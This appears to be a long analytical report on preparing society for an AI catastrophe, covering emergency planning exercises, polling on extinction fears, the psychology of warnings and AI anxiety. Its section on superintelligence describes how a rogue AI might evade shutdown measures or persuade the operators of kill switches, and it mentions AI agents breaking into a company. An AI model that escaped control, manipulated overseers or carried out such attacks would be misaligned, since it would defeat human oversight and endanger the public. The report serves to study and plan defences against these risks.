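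Their main recommendation is that developers test models for dangerous abilities and commit in advance to the precautions they will take at each level. They compare this to building codes that prevent fires, as opposed to fire escapes. Gruetzemacher writes almost entirely about what to do once an emergency has begun. He leaves out detection, and without it nobody would know when to trip his circuit breakers. Somani and colleagues cover more of the process, from shared warning signs to containment, but in less detail. Together, the proposals make a fuller plan than any one alone, and all of these writers want people to make the hard decisions before an emergency starts.

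Other governments have begun with exercises. RAND Europe and British and Canadian institutes ran one each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026, *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*). Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, helped host a full-day exercise in spring 2025, according to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*.

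An AI that spreads through the internet would cross borders, so countries need to coordinate their plans. RAND's players wanted a private channel to China for discussing rogue AI, set up before it was needed. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, similarly recommends working with adversaries on how to respond to incidents as they happen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to make societies resilient to AI as "uneven and largely untested".

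Exercises are only a weak test of these plans. RAND has run hundreds of them, and they are good at revealing what officials would need but not have. They can't show whether a shutdown would work, because the organisers decide what the imaginary AI can do. Also, in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe, 33 of the 50 players were analysts rather than current or former officials.

### What AI companies are planning

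Companies have been holding exercises too. *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately planning for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely cause is a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios, which it does not consider inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

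According to Axios, the planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. This may lead to better laws, or to laws that suit the companies, but it does not help a city that has lost its water supply.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which has long campaigned on AI risk, judged that no leading company had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for controlling increasingly powerful systems. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) adds that Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The assessment is more than a year old, and OpenAI has tightened its procedures since the Hugging Face incident.

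### What a canvass of experts can show

Some experts think society needs to prepare for much more than a sudden emergency. For *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026), Elon University invited more than 4,000 experts to say how people would cope as AI became more important in daily life. Between December 2025 and February 2026, 386 of them answered at least one question.

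Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives and in society within ten years, and 56% expected that it would then influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. 45% expected people to be "a little" or "not at all" resilient, while about half expected them to be somewhat to very resilient. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether people would be mostly satisfied with AI (33%), mostly dissatisfied (31%) or equally both (33%).

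Many of the essayists thought individual toughness would not be enough and wanted institutions to act first. They proposed independent safety audits, ways for people to challenge decisions made by AI, and community groups with a say in how it is used. Their greatest worry was that people would lose the ability to make their own choices, which is closer to gradual disempowerment than to RAND's cyberattack scenario.

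Anderson and Rainie state that the sample was not random. Fewer than one in ten of the people they invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually interested. The 45% who doubted people's resilience amount to at most 174 people, or about 4% of those invited. We therefore can't infer from these percentages what experts in general believe, let alone how resilient people will be. A canvass like this is more useful for collecting ideas, since a proposal can be good even if it comes from an unrepresentative group.

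### Whether preparation weakens prevention

Preparing for disasters could make AI companies less careful about causing them. Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because it is politically easier than slowing AI down or solving alignment. That is an advantage, but a government could buy generators and leave AI companies unregulated. None of these studies measures whether this happens with AI, and the evidence on whether promised remedies delay climate action is mixed.

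If AI could cause only disasters that society would survive, preparing for them could be worthwhile even if it made companies somewhat less careful. Suppose preparation halves the damage from each AI-driven blackout, but companies relax and blackouts become 50% more common. The total damage still falls to 0.5 × 1.5 = 75% of what it was. But such preparations can't make extinction less severe. If the same carelessness raised the chance of extinction from 2% to 3%, they could easily do more harm than good.

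This is a strong reason to keep the rules for developers, but hospitals should still have backup power. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation in addition to limits on AI. Adaptation and limits can also support each other. When companies report control incidents and near misses, regulators learn which safeguards are failing. Governments could also charge AI companies for part of the cost of preparing, so that companies would have a financial reason to be careful.

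### Whether any plan would help against a superintelligence

People who share Yudkowsky and Soares's view may think this planning is pointless, because a superintelligence would defeat any plan people could make. Research on last-resort measures gives them some support. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) describes a RAND study of three ways to stop a rogue AI worldwide: disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses, shutting down the internet, and sending other AI systems after it. The study found none of them reliable.

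Gruetzemacher accepts that a response plan is useless once humans can no longer regain control. He wants to prevent that situation with safeguards based on physical and mathematical limits that even a superintelligence could not get around. For example, robots could stop working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission to run. Power stations could have shutdown switches with no connection to a computer, so that no software could override them. An AI might still persuade the people who operate the switches, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that persuasion would be harder to guard against.

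He also hopes that strong defences would deter an AI from trying to take over. That could work only if the AI weighed its chances of success and thought people would use those defences.

The objection is much less convincing for weaker systems. Amodei fears that a group of agents might take over the internet within a year. Those agents would not be superintelligent, and disconnecting a power grid from the internet could limit the damage they did. Emergency plans work less well for gradual disempowerment. Gruetzemacher includes it among the accidents that circuit breakers should handle, but if people lose influence through thousands of sensible decisions over many years, there may never be a point at which a circuit breaker should be triggered.

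### Emergency powers

A government that can shut down networks to stop an AI can also use that power against a protest. Players in two of RAND's exercises raised security and civil rights concerns about putting shutdown switches in many products. A hacker who gained control of the switches could cause the disaster they were meant to prevent.

Officials who fear losing a race can also be tempted to bypass the usual checks. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a game in which some players thought the first country to build human-level general AI would gain a lasting advantage. They favoured an aggressive response that would have required the US government to cut short its normal procedures.

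Laws can limit emergency powers by naming the systems that officials may shut down and by making each order expire unless the legislature renews it. But an expiry date conflicts with Gruetzemacher's advice to keep measures in force until officials have confirmed that the threat is gone. If an AI can hide copies of itself, officials may never be able to confirm this, and a government that wanted to keep its powers would always have an excuse. Gruetzemacher recognizes part of this danger and would consider a recovery inadequate if it restored services but concentrated power.

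### Measures that help in any disaster

Many useful preparations need no new powers and do not depend on predictions about AI. RAND's players looked for "no-regret" measures, which make sense whoever is attacking, such as strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications. Manual controls for water, spare parts for the grid and stores of food would also help after a flood, a war or an ordinary cyberattack. Players in another RAND exercise wanted better monitoring and early warning of biological threats, which could also detect a natural epidemic (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*).

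Suppose manual controls for a city's water supply cost $10 million and would prevent $200 million of damage in a long breakdown. If storms and ordinary hackers have a 6% chance of causing such a breakdown during the equipment's lifetime, the expected saving is

0.06 × $200 million = $12 million

The city should then buy the controls even if its leaders agree with Trump that the danger from AI is a hoax. If the chance from other causes were only 4%, the expected saving would be $8 million, and the controls would be worth buying only if AI added at least one percentage point to that chance.

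Manual controls would keep the water running, but they would not have helped RAND's players identify their attacker. To do that, the government needs people who can analyse an unfamiliar AI system very quickly, and the players noted that most of these specialists work for private companies.

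## How warnings of extinction change what people believe and do

A city can install manual valves without persuading anyone that AI is dangerous, but slowing AI down in a democracy usually takes voters who want it. Many people who warn of extinction hope the warning will persuade voters to want this. But someone can believe the warning without supporting any particular policy, or support a policy without ever doing anything to advance it.

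### What people said in September 2026

Pollsters questioned Americans repeatedly in the weeks after Coxon's resignation, and found widespread worry:

- Public First polled 2,064 adults for Politico from September 13 to 15. According to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, or 63% in all. 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue.
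- YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS from September 16 to 18. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most worried about AI models harming people on their own, and even more worried about people using the models to harm others. They wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely.
- Ipsos polled 1,277 adults for Reuters over four days ending on September 20. In The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad.
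- Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival.

It is less clear what these people believe. "Moderate risk" doesn't specify a probability, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 30% might both choose it. People can also be somewhat concerned about something they think is very unlikely. When YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction in April 2023, 25% were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion. AI came fifth at 46%, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

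Poll answers about what to do depend heavily on the choices offered. Public First asked people whether to pause because AI is already good enough or continue for further benefits. Anyone who wanted to go more slowly had to pick one of these or say they didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. So the share of Americans who want to hold AI back could be 30%, 48% or 77%, depending on the question.

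When Quinnipiac asked people which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. The public's main fear therefore also differs from the one Coxon described. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers.

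### Why earlier polls are a poor comparison

*AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (Reuters, May 2023) reported that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation. The 12-point gap between this figure and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear has grown, because Quinnipiac's figure measures concern for human survival.

The same kind of comparison can also make fear seem to have fallen. In May 2026, 71% of Americans told YouGov that AI was developing too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In the October poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 64% said so. The Hugging Face incident and Coxon's resignation are unlikely to have calmed people. The difference may instead arise because the polls came from different organisations, which recruit people differently and may offer them different answer choices.

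It is safer to compare answers to the same question. Since 2023, pollsters have several times asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. The first two figures below come from YouGov, the second of them from YouGov (2023), and the third from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
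| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |

The fall is striking because AI improved so much over the same period. The heavily publicized warnings of spring 2023 did not start a steady rise in concern.

Concern has grown again since then, though apparently only among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

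Reuters and Ipsos also asked one question repeatedly. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first put in March. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If August's had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them is

√(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points

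A rise of 3 points could therefore easily be chance.

Much of the demand for regulation was there before September. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys, conducted in February–March and June–July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. Across the full samples, 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI in the first survey and 68% in the second, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area did rise, from 49% to 61%.

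Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reported similar results from a July survey of 5,154 adults. Half said they were worried about AI, and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share who were angry about AI had risen from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. Coxon was addressing a public that was already unhappy with AI.

### Outside the United States

Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), a Ukrainian report by Irtafax, gives the results. In every country, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. An average of 12% across the six countries thought this almost certain, compared with 17% in the United States.

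Support for a pause ranged from 45% in Germany to 51% in Britain, according to the Romanian broadcaster Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. It adds that most people in several of the countries would accept falling behind others in AI if this made development safer. Trump's voters were less willing to fall behind. Irtafax reports that almost half of them thought the United States must not do so, even if that meant taking risks.

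All six are rich Western countries, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in China or India. Tangermann reports in *Désabusé et Méfiant* that a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries in spring 2025 found many people more concerned than excited about AI. But Pew asked about AI in daily life, and someone may dislike chatbots without expecting AI to kill people. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* concludes from surveys in nine European countries that people want rules for AI, not bans.

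In 2016, only 5% of Britons told YouGov that robots or AI were among the three most likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden jump after six years of tracking, when ChatGPT and the first wave of warnings were in the news.

### Believing in extinction and caring more about something else

The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in late May and early June. 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of the two issues that mattered most to them. More than nine in ten of those who said extinction was likely, or 25% of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

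This makes little sense if taken literally, because nobody who expected AI to kill them soon would worry more about the price of petrol. Some people may have used the question to express a general dislike of AI. Others may expect extinction long after their own death. Still others may believe the warning but see nothing they can do about it.

### How fear might lead to action

Psychologists have a theory about this last possibility. The communication researcher Kim Witte set out the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain why frightening health campaigns sometimes work and sometimes fail. According to the model, a person who receives a warning makes two judgements, one after the other:

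1. How serious is the threat, and could it happen to me? If it seems minor or remote, the person ignores the message.
2. If the threat seems real, is there something that works against it, and can I do it? This is the question of efficacy.

Frightened people try to reduce the danger if they believe they can do something effective about it. If they don't, they try to reduce their fear. They may stop reading, tell themselves it won't happen, or decide that the person warning them is a fraud. Frightening them more makes this worse, because they have more fear to avoid.

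An experiment from the 1960s shows why the second judgement matters. Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. Students who read the more frightening booklets said they were more willing to get vaccinated, but they were no more likely to do so. Some students also received suggestions for fitting in a visit and a campus map showing the health centre. Of these, 28% got the vaccine, compared with 3% of the others.

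Later research supports part of the model. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 papers covering more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages generally worked, and they worked better when they also told people what to do. But the researchers found no conditions under which such messages backfired, so there is less support for the claim that fear without efficacy drives people away. Many of these studies were about health, where people can usually act alone, for example by getting a vaccine or giving up smoking.

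An ordinary person has no such remedy against superintelligence. They can vote, sign a petition or write to a politician, but these work only if many others do the same and the government then acts effectively. If the model is right, just telling people that AI may kill everyone will probably frighten them without leading them to do much.

Terror management theory, which Jeff Greenberg, Sheldon Solomon and Tom Pyszczynski developed in the 1980s, predicts a worse result. They argue that people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to beliefs and groups that give their lives a lasting meaning. In a typical experiment, half the participants write about their own death and half about something unpleasant but not fatal, such as dental pain. Everyone then reads an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the essay's author more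 harshly.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues use the theory to explain why warnings of extinction fail. They think a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" gets people's attention but then makes them defensive, so they dismiss it.

Researchers dispute the evidence for the theory. A 2010 review combined 277 experiments and found a fairly strong effect. But in 2022, 17 laboratories repeated a classic experiment with 1,550 participants and found no effect, even in those that had followed the original researchers' advice. The theory's defenders replied that many of the laboratories had tested too few people.

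Even if the theory is true, it does not clearly predict that people will dismiss warnings about AI. Under the theory, reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe, so someone who admires technology companies might reject the warning, while someone who has always distrusted those companies might embrace it.

### Whether warnings change beliefs

In experiments, people do not seem to reject warnings of extinction. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in total, mostly Americans and some Britons. One group read five news headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a fourth read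 nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of a single newspaper so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are modest, but participants read only five headlines.

*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a similar result from an experiment with 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. They became more concerned after reading a story about harm from AI, whichever story they read.

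A live event can have a larger effect, at least on newcomers. At the Harvard talk in March 2026, Kestin and Soares asked the audience the same questions before and after. The mean estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose much more, but mainly because people chose from seven wide bands and the middle answer moved from one band to the next. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 did not change it.

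| How much they had heard before | People | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 points |
| Self-described experts | 10 | −4 points |

One explanation is that the arguments persuade people who are hearing them for the first time, while experts have already taken them into account. Another is that experts are better at spotting the weak points. Only two of the ten experts changed their answer, both downwards, so this is weak evidence.

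The audience had chosen to come, and only about half of the 180 people there answered both surveys. The study had no comparison group and no later survey to see whether the change lasted. Soares, the speaker, is one of the paper's two authors. The questionnaires were anonymous, but people who have just listened to someone for an hour may still want to agree with him.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

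Critics often object that the warnings are too effective at frightening people. The 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". If people can worry about only so much, a reader who starts to fear extinction should become less concerned about biased software or lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test whether extinction warnings distract people from AI's present harms. The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, a difference that could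 easily be due to chance. On other measures, concern about present harms stayed the same or rose slightly. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones regardless of what they had read.

This is good evidence that, at least in the few minutes after reading them, the headlines do not make ordinary readers forget present harms. Hoes concludes in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to current ones.

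But the experiments don't test an important part of the critics' case, which is that fear of extinction could take money and attention away from present harms even if it did not change how much anyone worried about them. A person filling in a questionnaire can give every danger a high score, but a minister with one bill to put before parliament, a newspaper editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose. Testing whether this happens would mean studying budgets, laws and news coverage.

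### Whether warnings win support for policies

Someone who comes to fear AI more might want a pause, or might want their own country to build it first. An experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford tried to separate the effects of fear and hope. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about catastrophic risk from AI, or none. One article covered only the dangers, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

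The frightening article raised people's sense of danger the most. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of people who had read nothing. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most, but all three articles raised support for regulation by a federal agency about equally. The hopeful article frightened people less but made them more confident that regulation would work, and they found it more credible.

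This fits Witte's model quite well, since fear and the belief that something could be done both increased support. But the student wrote only one article of each kind, so something other than the articles' emotional tone could explain the difference. She also describes her statistical analysis as messy. Studies of climate change suggest that the kind of fear also matters. Among 418 people in Britain, those who felt fear about climate change were more likely to support climate policies, while those who felt dread were less likely to.

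Another way to alarm people is to tell them that the danger is close. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and a fourth group received no date.

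Only the group that read about 2060 was significantly more worried about losing jobs than the group given no date. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the later forecast more believable. None of the dates changed support for policies such as retraining or a universal basic income. The experiment was about jobs, not extinction, and it took place before AI agents were common. Still, it suggests that "by the end of the decade" is not necessarily more persuasive than "this century".

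Making a danger feel personal changes people's feelings more reliably than it changes the policies they support. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), researchers at the University of Michigan built an AI system that helps people write a story about their own life in a future where some risk has come true. They tested it on cuts to science funding and on attacks on satellites. Writing with the system made both risks feel much closer than writing about something unrelated did, by 0.80 and 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary). It also raised support for protecting satellites by 0.67 standard deviations, but raised support for science funding by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. The two risks felt almost equally close, so closeness alone cannot explain the difference.

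### Whether warnings make people act

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people do something, such as sign a petition or contact their local representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans a total of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions. Every question displayed four messages picked at random, and the person chose the most and the least compelling. Each message therefore appeared about

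1,063 × 15 × 4/18 ≈ 3,500 times

Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last. Young adults ranked the extinction messages fourth of the six, but in most other groups they were worst or second worst.

The method is good at ranking messages against each other, since respondents can't call everything important, but it can't measure how well any message works. Every question has to produce a winner and a loser, so the method would have ranked the themes from first to last whether all 18 messages had moved people to protest or none had any effect. Because each theme had only three messages, one weak message could greatly lower its score. A line about an AI therapist pulled down the score for mental health.

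More importantly, people may not act on the message they choose. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own job with political action. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain. If the most popular theme does not lead people to act, the ranking may be a poor guide to which themes would.

The researchers also note that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the warnings of 2023, while searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press reported that teenagers had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. These searches show what people did, not just what they said they preferred, and they support the view that a concrete story moves people more than an abstract one. But some people who worried about extinction may have used other search terms. Several of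 the researchers work for organisations that campaign on AI or advise campaigners, so they have good reason to want an accurate answer, but they also have a strategy to recommend.

The table compares the main experiments. A dash marks an outcome outside the study's main results.

| What people saw | Perceived danger | Support for policy | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction headlines | Rose slightly | – | – |
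| The Harvard talk | Rose by 6 points on average | Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96% | – |
| Frightening or hopeful articles | Rose most with the frightening one | Rose for regulation with all of them, and most for a pause with the frightening one | Slightly more people intended to read or talk about it |
| Earlier dates for AI that replaces workers | Hardly changed | No clear change | – |
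| 18 messages side by side | – | – | People found extinction the least compelling reason to act |

Fairly consistent evidence shows that warnings of extinction make people think extinction more likely, and some evidence shows that they increase support for regulation or a pause. Nothing in the table measures what people did afterwards. The tetanus experiment shows that people may not act on what they say, since the students who said they were more willing to get vaccinated were no more likely to do so.

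### Whether September 2026 proved the pessimists wrong

In November 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues wrote that three years of warnings about extinction had not led to mass mobilisation. Ten months later, Coxon's posts about the same danger reached a huge audience overnight. In the Reuters and Ipsos poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

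A great many people wanted to know more, at least for a few weeks, which is some evidence against the idea that people cannot bear to hear about extinction. If reminders of death made most of them turn away, it should have been hard for such a story to spread so far.

The public's reaction to Coxon's posts is easier to reconcile with the claim that a warning of extinction is weak by itself, because people had more than the warning to go on. Coxon was an insider who had given up valuable shares. Two months before the posts, AI agents had broken into a real company, so the danger was no longer purely hypothetical. The heads of the leading AI companies then agreed that they should slow down, which suggested that slowing down was possible. In Witte's terms, people had new reasons both to take the threat seriously and to think that something would work against it. Participants in the 2025 test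 had seen nothing similar, and nobody can say how the public would have reacted to Coxon's posts without the rest of this evidence.

The Argument's pollsters had expected something like this. In June they said that voters would see the danger as theoretical until they saw its effects in their own lives, but that opinion could then change quickly. They compared the issue to abortion, where polls did not show how strongly Americans would react to the end of *Roe v. Wade* until it happened.

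It is also unclear how much the public has mobilised. The polls measure opinions rather than actions, and on questions pollsters had asked before, the changes were small or confined to one side of politics. Politicians moved quickly. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September, and Trump signed an accord with the companies before the end of the month. But politicians may have been responding more to the companies' leaders and the press than to voters. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public does not rank an issue highly, elites mostly decide what happens.

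A better test would be to repeat The Argument's question and see whether more than 6% of voters now put AI among their top two issues. Researchers could also count calls to Congress, donations and attendance at protests, and check whether they were still high six months later. Concern about extinction fell ten points from just after the first open letter in 2023 to the end of 2024, which gives some reason to expect these numbers to fall too.

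Opposition to data centres may be more durable. It grew by 12 points in the months before Coxon resigned, and it became a prominent issue in the November elections. Data centres are noisy and use a lot of electricity. People who object to one can go to a local planning meeting, and sometimes they win.

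## How people can be prepared psychologically, and whether they should be

In 2026, several therapists described clients who feared that AI would kill everyone. A parent who lies awake with this fear has no part in planning for such a catastrophe.

### What therapists hear

Candice Thompson, a therapist in Silicon Valley, told the *New York Times* that clients' fears about AI had become a regular part of her workday. She had "never seen an existential threat like this", according to The Week's *AI anxiety has entered the therapy chat*. Asharq Al-Awsat, which published the *Times* article in Arabic, describes a mother in New Hampshire with obsessive-compulsive disorder. She thought about AI almost constantly for several days after reading the latest predictions of doom and learning that people use AI to make sexual images of others without their consent. Her therapist helped by reminding her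 that some things are beyond her control.

In the same article, the therapist Rachel Wood recalls asking psychologists at a workshop in Oregon whether their clients raised existential fears about AI. About half said yes. But therapists' reports do not measure how common a fear is. People in therapy are not typical of the population, and a psychologist can answer yes because of a single client. Suppose each psychologist has 40 clients and one client in 50 raises the subject. The share of psychologists who have heard it at least once is then

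1 − 0.98<sup>40</sup> = 55%

Therapists also hear a great deal about work. The New York psychologist Harvey Lieberman most often hears the fear of becoming useless, according to Mediafax's *Munca în era AI*, a Romanian report on CNBC interviews. Sha Sajadieh, who leads Stanford University's AI Index, told the *Washington Post* that most distress about AI concerns problems more immediate than extinction, according to Infobae's *Qué es la ansiedad por inteligencia artificial* (2026).

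### What the studies measure

AI anxiety is not a psychiatric diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence anxiety* (Jo, 2026) reviews the research and divides the anxiety into five overlapping kinds: fear of failing to keep up, of losing one's job or role, of AI systems that watch people or make decisions nobody can explain, of machines that seem human, and of a catastrophe for humanity. Different kinds call for different treatment. Retraining would help a lorry driver who sleeps badly because he expects a driverless lorry to take his job, but it wouldn't help a student who sleeps badly because she expects human extinction.

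The questionnaires are much better at detecting the driver's fear than the student's. Hajek, Zwar and colleagues (2025), in *Translation and validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale in German*, asked 3,270 adults in Germany to rate 21 statements from 1 to 7. The average total was 69.6, below the midpoint of 84. Eight statements are about learning to use AI, and others are about jobs, dependence, misuse and humanlike robots. One is about AI getting out of control and malfunctioning, but none is about extinction. A programmer who is comfortable using AI every day but expects it to kill her could therefore get a low score.

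People who scored higher on fear of AI also had more symptoms of general anxiety. The correlation was 0.34, so one score statistically accounts for about 12% of the variation in the other (0.34² ≈ 0.12). Hajek and colleagues measured both in a single survey, so we can't tell from their results whether fear of AI makes people anxious or anxious people are more likely to fear AI.

Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, report that 96% of participants in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death related to AI, but this figure is not credible as a measure of fear of AI. They recruited 300 people through social media and gave them a general questionnaire about death, guilt and meaning, with a phrase about recent AI developments added before each statement. A person who often worried about death could easily agree with the statements about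 death without thinking of AI. Nearly half the participants had not heard of recent developments such as ChatGPT.

Thriveworks, a company that sells therapy, found that about one in four Americans named AI as a source of anxiety, according to Boston 25 News' *Survey: 1 in 4 Americans are anxious about AI*. The figure does not show what about AI worries them.

Letting people explain their fears in their own words helps to separate them. For *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), the Pew Research Center surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in autumn 2025. Of those surveyed, 26% expected AI to have a negative effect on society. Within that group, 34% mentioned overreliance or the loss of critical thinking or creativity, a quarter mentioned jobs, and about one in ten called AI a threat or open to misuse. That last group comes to

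0.26 × 0.10 = 2.6%

of all teenagers, and it includes some who fear human misuse. An open question probably misses people who fear extinction but give another reason first, and Pew asked it a year before Coxon resigned. Still, fear of extinction was not what most of these teenagers had on their minds.

Researchers could measure fear of existential risk and fear of job loss separately. Jo describes an earlier model in which these are already separate parts of AI anxiety. Researchers still need a large, representative survey of both fears and of people's sleep, work and relationships, repeated with the same people a year later.

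### Children and nuclear war

In the early 1980s, psychiatrists worried that the threat of nuclear war was damaging a generation of children. William Beardslee and John Mack had given questionnaires to more than 1,000 American pupils between 1978 and 1980. Many wrote that they felt afraid and helpless, and some doubted they would live to have families.

The research had serious weaknesses. Beardslee and Mack did not choose the pupils at random, and their questions were about nuclear technology from the start, so a child who had never worried about it was likely to start worrying while answering. The psychiatrist Robert Coles, who interviewed children at length, found this dread mainly among the children of well-off parents who were active against nuclear weapons.

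Better evidence came from a national survey that asked final-year high school students the same questions each year. The share who often worried about nuclear war rose from under 10% in the mid-1970s to about 30% in 1982, though frequent worry doesn't necessarily mean a student is ill. A later Finnish study followed teenagers for five years and found that those who had often feared nuclear war were more likely to develop common mental disorders. But some of them may have been more anxious to begin with, and their fear of war may have been an early sign of that anxiety.

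Comparing AI with nuclear weapons is useful mainly as a warning about method, because a researcher who asks children whether AI will kill them will get frightening answers. The threats differ because everyone agreed that nuclear weapons existed and could destroy cities, whereas experts disagree about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. Young people also use AI every day. Gizmodo reports a 2026 poll of Generation Z in which 60% of those who did not use AI were anxious about it, compared with 28% of daily users. Using AI may calm people, or anxious people may avoid it.

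### Civil defence, and a leaflet from Sweden

Governments tried to prepare people for nuclear war. From the early 1950s, American schoolchildren watched a cartoon turtle called Bert teach them to duck and cover. This can help many miles from a nuclear explosion, where the main danger may be flying glass. Later generations laughed at the advice because a desk is no protection at the centre of the explosion. When a meteor exploded over Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, a teacher who saw the flash told her 44 pupils to get under their desks. The windows blew in and cut her badly, but the children were unhurt.

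Persuading adults was harder. President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare fallout shelters in 1961, but by 1965 they had built perhaps 200,000 home shelters, about one for every 300 households. In 1980 the British government published *Protect and Survive*, which advised families to lean doors against an inside wall and shelter behind them. The historian E. P. Thompson answered with a pamphlet, *Protest and Survive*. Membership of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament grew from about 4,000 in 1979 to about 100,000 in the mid-1980s, though the arrival of American cruise missiles was also a major reason.

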